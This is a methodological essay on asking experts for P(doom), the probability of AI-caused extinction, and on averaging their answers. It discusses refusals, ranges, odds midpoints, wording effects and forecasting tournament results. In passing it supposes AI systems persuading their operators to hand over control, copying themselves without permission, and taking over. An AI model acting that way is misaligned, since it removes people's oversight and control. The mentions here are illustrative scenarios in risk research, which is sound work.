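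How people act is another sign of how seriously they take a risk, but it is hard to interpret. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had mentioned probabilities of about 10–25% while their companies kept developing AI. They may not have meant what they said, or they may have believed it and thought that a rival would build the same systems anyway. An interviewer can ask whether the number has changed anything the expert does, and why or why not. Before mentioning extinction, the interviewer can also ask what worries the expert about AI. If an expert gives 5% but did not bring up extinction unprompted, that is worth recording with the number.

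This objection is strongest against a number somebody gives in a few seconds. It is weaker against the result of a long encoding interview.

### Thorstad on the urge to quantify

In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad said that exact probabilities are one model of uncertainty among many and that many people find them less suitable as uncertainty grows. Some philosophers then switch to ranges. Governments and oil companies that plan 50 or 100 years ahead often give up forecasting. They describe several possible futures and look for plans that would work tolerably well in all of them. Thorstad prefers this approach to giving numbers that mislead because they have no solid basis.

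But Thorstad does use numbers himself. The hosts recalled him saying elsewhere that, if he had to give a figure for existential risk, it would be a couple of orders of magnitude below Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), he asks for "extensive argument rather than manufactured probabilities", and he would give some far-fetched futures a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He mainly objects to unsupported numbers, especially small ones that people assign to enormous outcomes without new evidence, so that they dominate every calculation. An interviewer can partly meet this objection by publishing the expert's argument with her number, and leaving the number out if she has no argument.

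### An interview without numbers

Instead of asking for a probability, an interviewer can ask how AI would kill everyone and which step in that account the expert finds least convincing. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey, partly because it asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. In an interview, the expert can supply one. If the expert expects AI systems to persuade their operators to hand over control, other people can examine that claim, which they can't do with an answer of "3%".

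The interviewer should also ask what the expert has read about AI safety, because "I see no way it could happen" means more from someone who knows the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates and found that many experts highly skilled in machine learning had had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety.

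Interviewers need to choose the conditions in a question about AI risk more carefully than in one about a natural hazard. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that we can ask how likely an asteroid is to wipe us out if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable as part of making them useful, so it is hard to imagine a world in which nobody works on safety. The interviewer could instead ask what the expert expects if companies do only what is needed to sell their products, and then what the expert expects if governments step in.

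An expert can rank risks without estimating the probability of each. "Which is more likely to kill everyone by 2100, AI or an engineered pandemic?" is easier to answer than a question about percentages. The interviewer has to say whether to rank risks by likelihood or by how much attention they deserve. The Center for AI Safety's well-known statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war is a comparison of the second kind. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the statement but praise its bluntness. Its signatories include Dan Hendrycks, whose P(doom) was above 80% in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, who that year put the probability of a catastrophe at around 20%, so people can agree on a ranking and still disagree widely about the risk.

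The interviewer can also ask what the expert might see in the next two years that would make her more worried or less worried, then compare her answers with what happened. If she can't name anything, that is informative too. The tournament's organisers offered participants money for persuading others, but reported that few changed their minds.

### What words leave open

Without numbers, readers can misread words such as "unlikely" as badly as Kennedy misread "a fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs invasion. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies in which people put numbers on such words. On average, they took "rare" to mean a 10% risk and "very likely" to mean 84%, but answers varied widely between studies and between people in the same study. European medicine leaflets use "rare" for side effects that affect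 fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients, so the average reader overestimates the risk at least a hundredfold.

Official scales for probability words help only a little. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, they define "unlikely" as roughly 30% or less. That range includes both the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 75th percentile of 12%, which is more than 30 times as high.

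If an interviewer records both a word and a number, their order matters. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely", "20% chance" and the two together in either order. People tended to think of outcomes at or beyond the very end of the possible range when "unlikely" stood alone or came first, but not when "20% chance" came first.

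People can also know exactly what number someone has given and still disagree about whether it is frightening. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic.

### Do decisions imply a probability anyway?

Another reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines what probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. Letting development continue implies a judgment that the risk is below that limit.

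The philosopher Richard Chappell makes a similar argument about charity in *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade-offs*. He thinks people who won't estimate a benefit because it is hard to measure usually end up counting it as zero. A commenter replies that they can instead suspend judgement and decide on other grounds.

Governments can clearly make some decisions without a probability of extinction. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), for example, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders, which would help against biological attacks whether or not the attackers used AI. A ban on powerful AI models is harder to decide on this way, because it may be justified if the probability is 10% but not if it is 0.01%. In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against strong restrictions without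 giving a probability. They say that such measures would gain a few months at most and would need ever wider government powers to enforce. But someone who thought extinction 50% likely might still support the restrictions to gain those months.

An expert's decision puts only a rough limit on her probability, and it also depends on her values and the downsides of each option. An expert who rejects a ban may think the risk is small, or may think it is large but that a ban wouldn't work. The interviewer can tell these apart by asking, "How high would the risk have to be before you'd want development stopped?" If she says 5% and doesn't want it stopped now, her own probability is presumably below 5%.

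### How to record a refusal

People give no answer for different reasons. Dietterich rejected the questions. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, was also invited to the survey but didn't take part. She told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. Thorstad might refuse because he thinks the evidence doesn't support a number, and an employee might refuse because she fears her company's reaction. A summary that records all four as "no answer" leaves out Dietterich's and Thorstad's objections and would wrongly suggest that Mitchell had one.

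The interviewer should write down the exact question, the expert's reason, in her own words, for not giving a number, and whether she declined the whole interview, declined only this question, or gave a number and later withdrew it. He should also mark the questions he never asked. Readers of Euan McLean's chart, for example, can't tell whether the interviewees without an estimate refused to give one. If the expert offers anything in place of a number, he should record that too. An entry might read: "Declined to give a probability of extinction by 2100, because 'there's nothing to base it on'. Thinks it less likely than extinction from a pandemic. Would worry more if AI systems began copying themselves without permission."

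Leaving out refusals can bias a summary considerably. Suppose an interviewer speaks to 20 experts, of whom twelve give probabilities that average 10% and eight decline. If he reports "an average of 10%", readers will assume that the eight would have answered much like the twelve. But the average for all 20 would be about 6% if the eight are sceptics who would have said 0.1%, and 18% if they are worried employees who would have said 30%. He can report that 12 of 20 gave a number, that their average was 10%, and why each of the other eight declined. Entering each refusal as 0% or 50% wouldn't correct the bias, because either number would be his own guess.

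## What happens when ranges are turned into numbers

Ranges, like refusals, are hard to summarize. To average answers that include a range such as "1–10%", an analyst has to convert the range to a single number, drop it or report two results. Readers rarely see this step. The choice can double the result or leave it unchanged, and the analyst can work out which to expect with simple arithmetic.

### Formulas for one range

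Here *a* is the lower end of the range and *b* is the upper end. Leaving out a person who gave a range requires no formula, but it assumes that she would have answered much like the people who remain.

The arithmetic midpoint is (*a* + *b*)/2, which is 5.5% for a range of 1–10%. On the odds scale, it is closer to the top of the range, since the odds at 5.5% are almost six times the odds at 1%, while the odds at 10% are less than twice those at 5.5%. The arithmetic midpoint is exactly right if the two ends belong to two scenarios that the expert considers equally likely. The researcher in the invented interview thought the milder scenario was three times as likely as the other, so her number was 3.25%.

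The geometric mean of a range from *a* to *b* is √(*ab*), which gives 3.2% for 1–10%. That is about three times the lower end, and the upper end is about three times that. But the result depends on whether the analyst converts the probability of extinction or the probability of survival. An expert who gives 10–90% for extinction also gives 10–90% for survival. Both ranges have a geometric mean of 30%, so the two probabilities add up to 60% instead of 100%.

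The odds midpoint avoids this. The analyst turns both ends into odds, takes the geometric mean of the odds, and turns the result back into a probability:

*o* = √[*a*/(1 − *a*) × *b*/(1 − *b*)], and then *p* = *o*/(1 + *o*).

For 1–10%, the odds are 1/99 and 1/9, *o* is about 0.0335 and *p* is again 3.2%. The odds midpoint also gives the same result whether the analyst converts the range to a single number before or after updating on new evidence. For example, evidence that multiplies the odds of extinction by ten moves the expert's range to about 9–53%, whose odds midpoint is 25%, and updating the 3.2% also gives 25%. With arithmetic midpoints, the analyst gets 37% if he converts before the update and 31% if he converts after it.

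The analyst could also spread a probability distribution over the range from *a* to *b* and take its average. If he spreads it evenly over percentage points, he gets the arithmetic midpoint again. If he spreads it evenly over the logarithm of the odds, the average is ln[(1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)] divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the odds at *b* and the odds at *a*. For 1–10%, that is ln 1.1/ln 11, or 4.0%. Half of this distribution lies below 3.2%, but the high values pull the average up. The analyst has to choose the shape of the distribution himself, because the expert gave only the two ends of the range.

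| Range | Arithmetic midpoint | Geometric mean | Odds midpoint | Average of an even spread over log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| 10–50% | 30% | 22% | 25% | 27% |
| 10–90% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

These differences can change a policy decision. A government that acts only on risks above 5% would act if it used the arithmetic midpoint of 1–10%, but not if it used the odds midpoint.

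The remaining option is to keep both ends of each range and calculate the final result twice, once with every *a* and once with every *b*. This assumes only that the number the expert would have given lies inside her range. That assumption can be wrong, since almost a third of the people who gave Giustinelli and colleagues a number and then a range chose a range that excluded the number. But it is the weakest assumption available to an analyst who can't ask the expert what she meant by her range.

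### Five experts, several averages

Suppose five experts answer 0.5%, 1–10%, 10%, 10–50% and 25%. In a second sample, the expert who said 10% says 3–20% instead, and the other four answers stay the same.

| Treatment of ranges | First sample: mean | First sample: median | Second sample: mean | Second sample: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 11.8% | 10% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Arithmetic midpoint | 14.2% | 10% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
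| Geometric mean | 12.2% | 10% | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| Odds midpoint | 12.7% | 10% | 12.4% | 8.1% |
| Lower ends | 9.3% | 10% | 7.9% | 3% |
| Upper ends | 19.1% | 10% | 21.1% | 20% |

In the first sample, the mean can lie anywhere from 9.3% to 19.1%, depending on how the analyst turns the ranges into numbers, but the median is always 10%. In the second sample, which differs by only one answer, the median can lie anywhere from 3% to 20%, which makes it less certain than the mean.

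The uncertainty in the mean equals the average width of all the answers, counting each point estimate as zero. The widths in the first sample are 0, 9, 0, 40 and 0 percentage points, which average 9.8, the gap between 9.3% and 19.1%. If 20 of 1,000 survey respondents give ranges 30 points wide, the mean is uncertain by only 0.6 points. If six of 17 interviewees do the same, it is uncertain by more than ten. Ranges are therefore a minor problem in a large survey where few people give them, but a serious one in a typical interview study.

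When the number of answers is odd, the median stays the same whatever numbers replace the ranges, provided the middle answer is a point estimate and no range extends across it. Both ranges in the first sample stop at 10%, so neither can change the median. In the second sample, however, the middle answer is itself a range.

If ranges do extend across the middle of the answers, they can shift the median, but the fewer there are, the less they can shift it. If 96 of 101 answers are point estimates and five are ranges, the median will lie between the 46th and 51st point estimates in order of size, even if all five ranges are turned into very low numbers or all five into very high ones. People like round numbers, so those two estimates may well be the same, say 5%, in which case the ranges don't affect the median.

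Reports also count how many experts' estimates exceed some threshold. How a range is turned into a number can change this count only if the range contains the threshold. In the first sample, three of the five experts' estimates are certainly above 5%, and the 1–10% estimate might be a fourth.

The method of averaging the experts' answers often matters more than the method of converting ranges to numbers. Some analysts take the geometric mean of the experts' odds instead of the mean of their probabilities. With odds midpoints for the two ranges, this gives 6.8% for the first sample, compared with a mean of 12.7%. Switching between conversion formulas moved the mean by only two points. But the geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to extreme answers. If one expert says "zero", as Pat Hayes did to Alexander Kruel, the result for the whole group is 0%, regardless of the other answers.

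Whether a range counts as wide depends on the scale. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given a range from 99.9% to 99.999999%. Its ends are about a tenth of a percentage point apart, so for an ordinary mean it is practically a point estimate. On the odds scale, the upper end is about 100,000 times the lower one.

### "At least 10%"

Some experts give only one bound. Taken literally, "at least 10%" means 10–100%, and "less than 1%" means 0–1%. The conversion formulas work badly for such ranges. For 10–100%, the arithmetic midpoint is 55%, the geometric mean is 32% and the odds midpoint is 100%, because the odds of a certainty are infinite. Using the odds midpoint would therefore mean recording an expert who said "at least 10%" as certain of extinction.

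Carrying the bounds through the calculation still works, but the resulting range may be too wide to be useful. If the expert who said 25% in the first sample instead says "at least 10%", the mean can be anywhere from 6.3% to 34.1%. The median stays at 10%, because the new answer can't be below that. This is a good reason to report the median when several answers have only one bound.

The common mistake is to drop "at least" and keep the number. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, an online explainer, describes a report in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of several steps towards an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI. The explainer calls his figure of ">10%" his "final estimate". Carlsmith's estimate could be 11% or 40%, so a reader who enters 10% in a spreadsheet has replaced a range with a number just below it.

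Aird (2020), working with the research group Convergence Analysis, compiled a database of published estimates of existential risk from all causes, and one copy of it contains this mistake. The philosopher John Leslie had written in 1996 that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries was "perhaps as high as 70 percent", which Aird entered as a risk "at or above 30%". The astronomer Martin Rees had put the odds that present civilisation would survive the century at "no better than fifty-fifty", which implies a risk of at least 50%. Additional columns in that copy convert these lower bounds into single values of 30% and 50%, and then into risks per century of 6.9% and 51%.

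The average in the same copy left out two other lower bounds: "probably at or above 25%", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and "probably at or above 3%", from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Neither entry had a usable number of years, so the formula for the risk per century returned an error. A lower bound was therefore counted as an estimate only if it came with a usable number of years.

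The eight entries that remained have a mean of 18.2% per century and a median of 17.6%. One of them was a range of 0.3–0.4% per year, which the copy reduces to 0.35%. If Leslie's and Rees's answers can run up to 100% and the yearly range keeps both its ends, the mean can lie anywhere from 17.8% to 36.4%, but the median only from 17.6% to 19.3%. Reading lower bounds as estimates therefore may have halved the mean and barely touched the median. (The figures mix extinction with the collapse of civilisation, so neither average is a probability of one event.)

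Dropping "at least" makes an average too low, and dropping "less than" makes it too high. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel, because people would have to give both kinds of bound equally often and equally far from their true opinions. An expert who wants to show that AI deserves attention needs only a lower bound, because "at least 10%" is easier to defend than "35%" and is alarming enough. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that this habit leaves readers with the lowest number the speaker finds reasonable. An interviewer can fix this by also asking what number would be too high.

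Ranges that start at zero cause a related problem. A 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, also in Aird's database, gave a 0–10% probability that AI would cause civilisation to collapse without recovery, or end all human life, within 100 years. The arithmetic midpoint is 5%, but the geometric mean and the odds midpoint are both 0%, which would mean that this can't happen. An analyst might replace the zero with a small number to avoid this. Using 0.1% gives a geometric mean of 1%, while using 0.001% gives 0.1%, so the result would depend more on the analyst's arbitrary choice than on the report's estimate.

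### Ranges in published lists

Several people and groups collect public statements of P(doom). Simon Fraser University's chart shows a range wherever somebody gave one, so readers can see who was vague. It also groups people by their reasons, especially whether they think outside control of AI systems is enough, rather than by their numbers alone. Showing the range avoids inventing a single number within it, but a bar from 10% to 90% still doesn't show what its ends mean.

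A list in an online encyclopedia covered 39 people in November 2026. Sixteen had a single number, 14 had a range and nine had only one bound. An analyst who kept only the single numbers would discard more than half of the list and get a mean of 34% and a median of 17.5%. If the analyst kept everyone and allowed any value within their bounds, the mean could be anywhere from 30% to 48% and the median anywhere from 10% to 50%.

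The median does worse than the mean here because so many answers are ranges that span the middle of the distribution. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because the people on the list are famous rather than representative and their answers concern different events and deadlines.

The notes to the list also show how much a range can hide:

- The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 5–50% depends on the definition of doom, so its midpoint is the probability of no particular event.
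- Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, appears with 10–90%. In the passage behind this entry, he was criticising anyone who would put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%, on the assumption that very powerful AI arrives soon. He was describing which opinions he found reasonable, and his own may be much more definite.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, appears with ">0%" because he called the risk "big enough to take seriously". This turns a phrase into a bound that almost everybody would accept, including people who think the risk negligible.

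Converting Karnofsky's entry to 50% would misreport him whichever formula was used, because the entry already misrepresented what he said. An analyst working from a list needs to check the original statements for at least the widest ranges, since these influence the bounds most.

Aird handled this better than most in his database. He converted every estimate into a percentage but kept the original expression beside it, so Toby Ord's total existential risk appears as "~17% (~1 in 6)". He also left ranges as ranges. Stuart Armstrong gave several figures in an interview for the chance of humanity not surviving AI, and Aird's entry reads "50, 40, or 33%", with a note that Armstrong said the number "fluctuates a lot". Aird left users to decide how to include that entry in an average.

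Such care can be lost later, because lists borrow from each other. Aird built his database after three researchers had published a collection of estimates with a 2020 journal article, according to CSER, a research centre on existential risk at the University of Cambridge. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* draws heavily on Aird's database. If somebody turns a bound into a single number, everyone who copies it repeats the mistake, and agreement between lists may look like independent confirmation. Aird also warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen each other's figures, so the estimates themselves aren't independent either.

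A range in a list may not describe anyone's uncertainty. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, lists machine learning researchers with their mean answer in 2023 and adds medians of "5-10%", which come from differently worded questions. Many of the researchers gave answers far outside 5–10%, and each may have been quite definite. The range looks similar to Hilton's 1–10%, but his is one man's answer to one question.

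### One interval among 44 replies

In May 2021, Bensinger sent a two-question survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety, and second because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. Both questions cover far more than extinction. Respondents could type any answer, and one gave ranges, "[0.1, 0.5]" for the first question and "[0.1, 0.9]" for the second.

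Bensinger plotted replies as points, with one question on each axis. He left out this person, who had answered both questions with ranges, but he noted the omission and printed the two ranges, so readers could still see the full answer. Drawn to scale, it would have been a rectangle covering almost a third of the chart.

He also reported means of about 30% and 40% and medians of 20% and 30%, without explaining whether they included the interval answers. Including them would make little difference, because 43 other people gave numbers for each question. If those 43 answers average exactly 30% on the first question, adding the interval answer at any point in its range gives a mean between 29.5% and 30.5%. If they average 40% on the second question, where the range is 80 points wide, the mean is between 39.3% and 41.1%.

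The interval of 10–50% could have affected a count of answers above 10%. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five organisations would put more than 10% on a claim close to his first question. Of the 19 respondents who fitted his description, 11 (58%) did. His count excluded the respondent who gave the interval, because they had not named an employer. Including them would have made the result 11 or 12 out of 20 (55% or 60%), depending on whether the interval was treated as more than 10%, and the prediction would still have failed.

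*Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, a ranking by the French campaign group Pause IA, includes an average of the opinions of 44 AI safety researchers in 2021, almost certainly taken from this survey. The description is slightly wrong, because at most 43 people gave a number for each question and some respondents worked on strategy or in other roles rather than on technical safety. Neither error changes the average much, but readers of the ranking can't tell that one of the 44 declined to choose a number.

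Many respondents who chose a single number were hardly more certain. Bensinger noted that a large number of respondents called their probabilities uncertain or unstable, or thought they might change with more time. One person answered 50% to the second question but added that the most plausible narrow reading might lower the answer to 15%. Another answered 56% and said that a literal reading would make it 38%. Both appear on the chart as points. If they had typed "15–50%" and "38–56%", they would have expressed much the same opinions, but Bensinger would have had three ranges to deal with instead of one.

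### Do people who give ranges hold different views?

Leaving out ranges biases the mean only if the people who gave them would, on average, have given different numbers from the rest. The bias equals the share of people who gave ranges multiplied by the difference between the two groups' averages. In the first sample, two of the five people (40%) gave ranges. The other three average 11.8%, while those two could average anything from 5.5% to 30%. Judging from the answers alone, leaving them out could have made the mean anywhere from 2.5 points too high to 7.3 points too low.

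Leaving out experts who give ranges could bias the average in either direction. If employees give vague ranges to hide high estimates, the remaining average would be too low. It would be too high if the ranges came from experts who see many obstacles to extinction but don't trust their own reasoning, and so say something like "0.1–5%". Ranges might also come mostly from people in the middle, since someone who finds extinction impossible says "zero" and someone who finds it nearly certain has little room for a range. Leaving them out would then make the group look more divided than it is, even if the mean were right.

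Half of the 16 point estimates in the encyclopedia's list are at most 5% or at least 70%, but only three of the 14 ranges have midpoints that extreme. The means are close, at 34% for the point estimates and 31% for the midpoints. The difference in extreme values seems to support the third possibility, but it may mostly result from using midpoints, because a wide range has a central midpoint whatever the person believes. For example, the midpoint of 10–90% is 50%.

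Whether an expert gives a range may also depend as much on the subject as on the expert. Pamlin and Armstrong gave single numbers for nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts in the same report that gave 0–10% for AI. If experts tend to switch to ranges for AI, those who give ranges need not have unusual opinions, and may just be using a range to show that the question is hard.

Surveys that accept only a number can't show how respondents turn a range into one. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods reports that, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, so people rarely skipped questions. But a "5" from someone who would have preferred to write "1–10%" is recorded like any other answer. AI Impacts asks test respondents to think aloud as they work through draft questions. Recordings of such sessions could show how people turn a vague opinion into a number, and whether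 they pick the middle, the bottom or the most familiar figure in their range.

To test this directly, a researcher could ask experts an open question and let them answer in any form. The researcher would then ask those who gave a range for their best single number, and ask those who gave a number whether they would rather have given a range. The researcher could then compare the two groups' single numbers, and see where in their ranges people put their best guesses and whether those are closer to the arithmetic midpoint or the odds midpoint.

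The test needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points at the usual 5% significance level, if individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If only one expert in ten volunteers a range, it needs about 1,400 experts in total, many times more than any of the interview projects has reached. An interviewer who talks to 17 people can't find out whether those who give ranges differ from the rest. But she can ask each of them for a best single number as well as a range, so that she drops as few people as possible from the average, and record who can't give a single number.

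## How much the answer depends on the wording and response format

An expert who gives a best single number may be reporting a belief she already held or making up a number that suits the question. Researchers can check by asking her about the same event in a different form. If she has a stable belief, her two answers should be about equal.

Comparing answers to two wordings is a fair test of the wording's effect only if both describe the same event. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The institute also asked about the next 1,000 years and widened the event to include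 AI disasters that at least halve the human population and greatly reduce wellbeing. The worried group then answered 40% and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics largely expected the danger to come later, and both groups' answers were consistent with their earlier ones because the second question had a later deadline and covered more outcomes.

AI researchers also answer differently when only the form of the question changes. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey about future dates, not extinction, in which the organisers asked for predictions in two ways. They either named a probability (10%, 50% or 90%) and asked for the year by which the chance would reach that level, or named a period (10, 25 or 50 years) and asked for the probability. Someone who sees a 50% chance within 25 years should answer "25 years" to one question and "50%" to the other, but the two forms gave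 different results for every prediction in the survey. The organisers averaged the results.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament ran from June to October and gave its 169 participants far more time than a survey does. They first made forecasts in private, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and argued with people who disagreed. The median forecast for the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters.

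The organisers could not pay anyone for being right about extinction. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money instead rewarded things such as persuasive arguments and correct forecasts of smaller events on the way to extinction. For the long-run questions, the organisers also paid participants for predicting one another's answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) discuss this method, which they call reciprocal scoring, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. A participant who thinks the probability of extinction is 10% but expects the others' median answer to be 1% can report both numbers, and she earns the reward if the median is close to 1%.

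Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think hard about a question even when their answers can't be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities of extinction from every source. This may mean that better forecasters are less worried, but it doesn't show that the lower probabilities are right. The method also can't detect whether the response format affects the answers. If asking for percentages raises everyone's answers, a participant who predicts the inflated median still scores well.

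The answers changed only moderately over four months of argument. The AI experts' median fell from 6% in the private first stage to 3% at the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger puts little weight on this change, since news during the tournament could have caused it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

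This persistence suggests that many participants held real opinions, though part of it may come from who they were and what they read. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. The superforecasters received the same list and still ended far below 5%, so the list can't have determined everyone's answer.

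The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 tournament questions settled by mid-2025, so these shorter-term results don't show which group to believe.

### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The institute also asked 912 college graduates, recruited online, the extinction questions. When they answered in percentages, their medians were between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger first wondered what the institute had learned from the superforecasters and experts that it couldn't have learned from "random people on the internet".

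The institute then went back to people from the same sample with a different format. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning at some point in a person's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate each risk as a "1-in-X" chance by filling in X.

| Event by 2100 | Median in percent | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Size of the drop |
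|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Someone with a settled probability of 2% would not change it to 1 in 30 million after reading about lightning. But the ratio between the two risks hardly changed, with the median for AI at 40% of the median for all causes in the first format and 50% in the second. The graduates may have had a fairly steady idea of how dangerous AI is compared with other threats, but no definite idea of how probable extinction is.

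The institute changed both the list of examples and the form of the answer, so it's unclear which caused the drop. One reader commenting on the institute's announcement blamed the form, because people usually see percentages in contexts such as elections, where the chances lie between about 5% and 95%, and "1 in X" in contexts such as lotteries. Another reader suspected the examples, several of which were extremely rare events, and proposed a test. One group would see the rare events written as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%, and another would see only fairly common events written as "1 in X", such as a fair die landing on five. The first group should give lower answers than the second if the examples matter more, and higher answers if the form does.

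The institute tested the examples to some extent in a later survey by removing the rarest events from the list. Several people then chose the lowest probability that was left. Karger thinks they may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may only have wanted to say that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, "1 in 30 million" and the earlier "2%" were both just ways of saying "unlikely" in the units offered.

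In September 2024, Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the second format on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, commenting under the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most of the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The tournament results give some support to this view. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, so they were willing to write very small percentages. For 2100, some of them answered exactly zero, and the highest of the other answers was about 100 billion times the lowest.

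Even a much smaller effect on experts than on the public would matter. If the change of format lowered the experts' median by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the factor for the public, their 3% would become 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. Many people who cite the 3% as a reason for urgent action would find 1 in 20,000 less persuasive. Until somebody runs the test on experts, an interviewer can't assume either that their answers would stay about the same or that they would fall drastically.

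### Why small probabilities are hard to state in percent

People who answer in percent tend to use whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, which is 300,000 times as large as 1 in 30 million. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely can write 0%, which sounds like "impossible", 1%, which may be far too high, or a decimal with several zeros, which most people have little practice using. Karger points out that very rare events don't usually come up in daily life, so people have no feeling for the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

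Avital Morris, in a 2023 post written with the institute, explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but tend to give them too much weight once asked to think about them. An interview about extinction makes people think about it for longer than a survey question would. The post also mentions the argument that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should be cautious and treat the second as if it were the first. The institute's response is to test whether forecasters can tell them apart, for example by checking whether their judgements of tiny probabilities contradict each other.

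The "1 in X" format makes small probabilities easy to write, because each zero added to X divides the probability by ten, but it makes large ones awkward. A 40% chance is "1 in 2.5", and no whole number for X gives a probability between 50% and 100%. An expert who believes 70% would have to write "1 in 1.4", which is as awkward as writing 1 in a million as a percentage. The format can also affect how large the same probability seems. One participant in the discussion thought that 0.1% sounds like a low estimate of extinction and 1 in 1,000 like a high one.

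Comparison events give people something to measure against. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States will die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed below 1 in a million. He then told her the figure for lightning, about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that dangerous allergies are probably more common than lightning deaths and raised her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of around 1 in 50,000. So such examples don't always lower people's estimates. The comparison also helped because she knew something that connected the two events. An AI researcher has no similar way to reason from lightning deaths to human extinction from AI, and may simply choose an answer near the example.

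Public polls also differ enough that a reader who saw only one could get a very different idea of what the public thinks. Rethink Priorities (2024) mentions its earlier poll of US respondents, in which the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The median among the institute's graduates was 2%. The samples differed as well as the questions, so the format can't explain the whole difference.

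### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

People also round their answers. A researcher whose belief is somewhere between 3% and 7% will often say 5%, and so will one who has no definite belief but knows that 5% is a respectable answer. If many people answer 5%, the median can stay there even as opinions change. Rounding can also make a survey look more precise than it is. The confidence interval for a median is narrow when many answers lie close to it, so many answers of 5% produce a narrow interval even if everyone who gave that answer was unsure. The interval measures only how precisely the survey has located the median answer.

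An answer of "50%" is ambiguous because some people use "fifty-fifty" to mean "I have no idea". Researchers call the resulting surplus of 50s the fifty-fifty blip. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) compared probabilities presented in words, in numbers and in both. The blip was smaller when numbers appeared, with or without words. Participants were interpreting someone else's probabilities, so the result supports using numbers in a report more directly than it supports any way of asking an expert.

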